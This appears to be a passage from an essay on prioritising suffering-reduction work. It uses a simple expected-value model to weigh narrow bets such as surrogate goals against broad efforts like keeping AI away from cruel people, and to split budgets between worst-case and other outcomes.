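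Suppose there are 100 scenarios, and one of them accounts for half of all expected suffering. A narrow project can remove 1% of any one scenario, while a broad project removes 0.05% of every scenario. The narrow project prevents more suffering in expectation if we have more than about a 9% chance of picking the largest scenario. Choosing at random would give us only a 1% chance, so we need at least a little knowledge of which scenario is largest. If all 100 scenarios mattered equally, the broad project would prevent five times as much suffering.

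By this standard, surrogate goals are a fairly narrow bet on one kind of conflict. Keeping AI away from cruel people is broader, because it guards against many kinds of tyranny. Broad work isn't necessarily safer, though, because a larger movement could spread mistaken priorities, and its effect on any particular catastrophe is harder to trace.

Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* recommends splitting resources between worst cases and other outcomes but doesn't specify the shares. A simple model gives a rough idea. It assumes that each doubling of the budget for either group prevents the same fraction of the suffering in that group. The best split then matches each group's share of expected suffering. With Baumann's range for future suffering, the worst 1% of outcomes should get between about half and 88% of the budget. If it is ten times harder to make progress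 on them, their share falls to between 9% and 42%.
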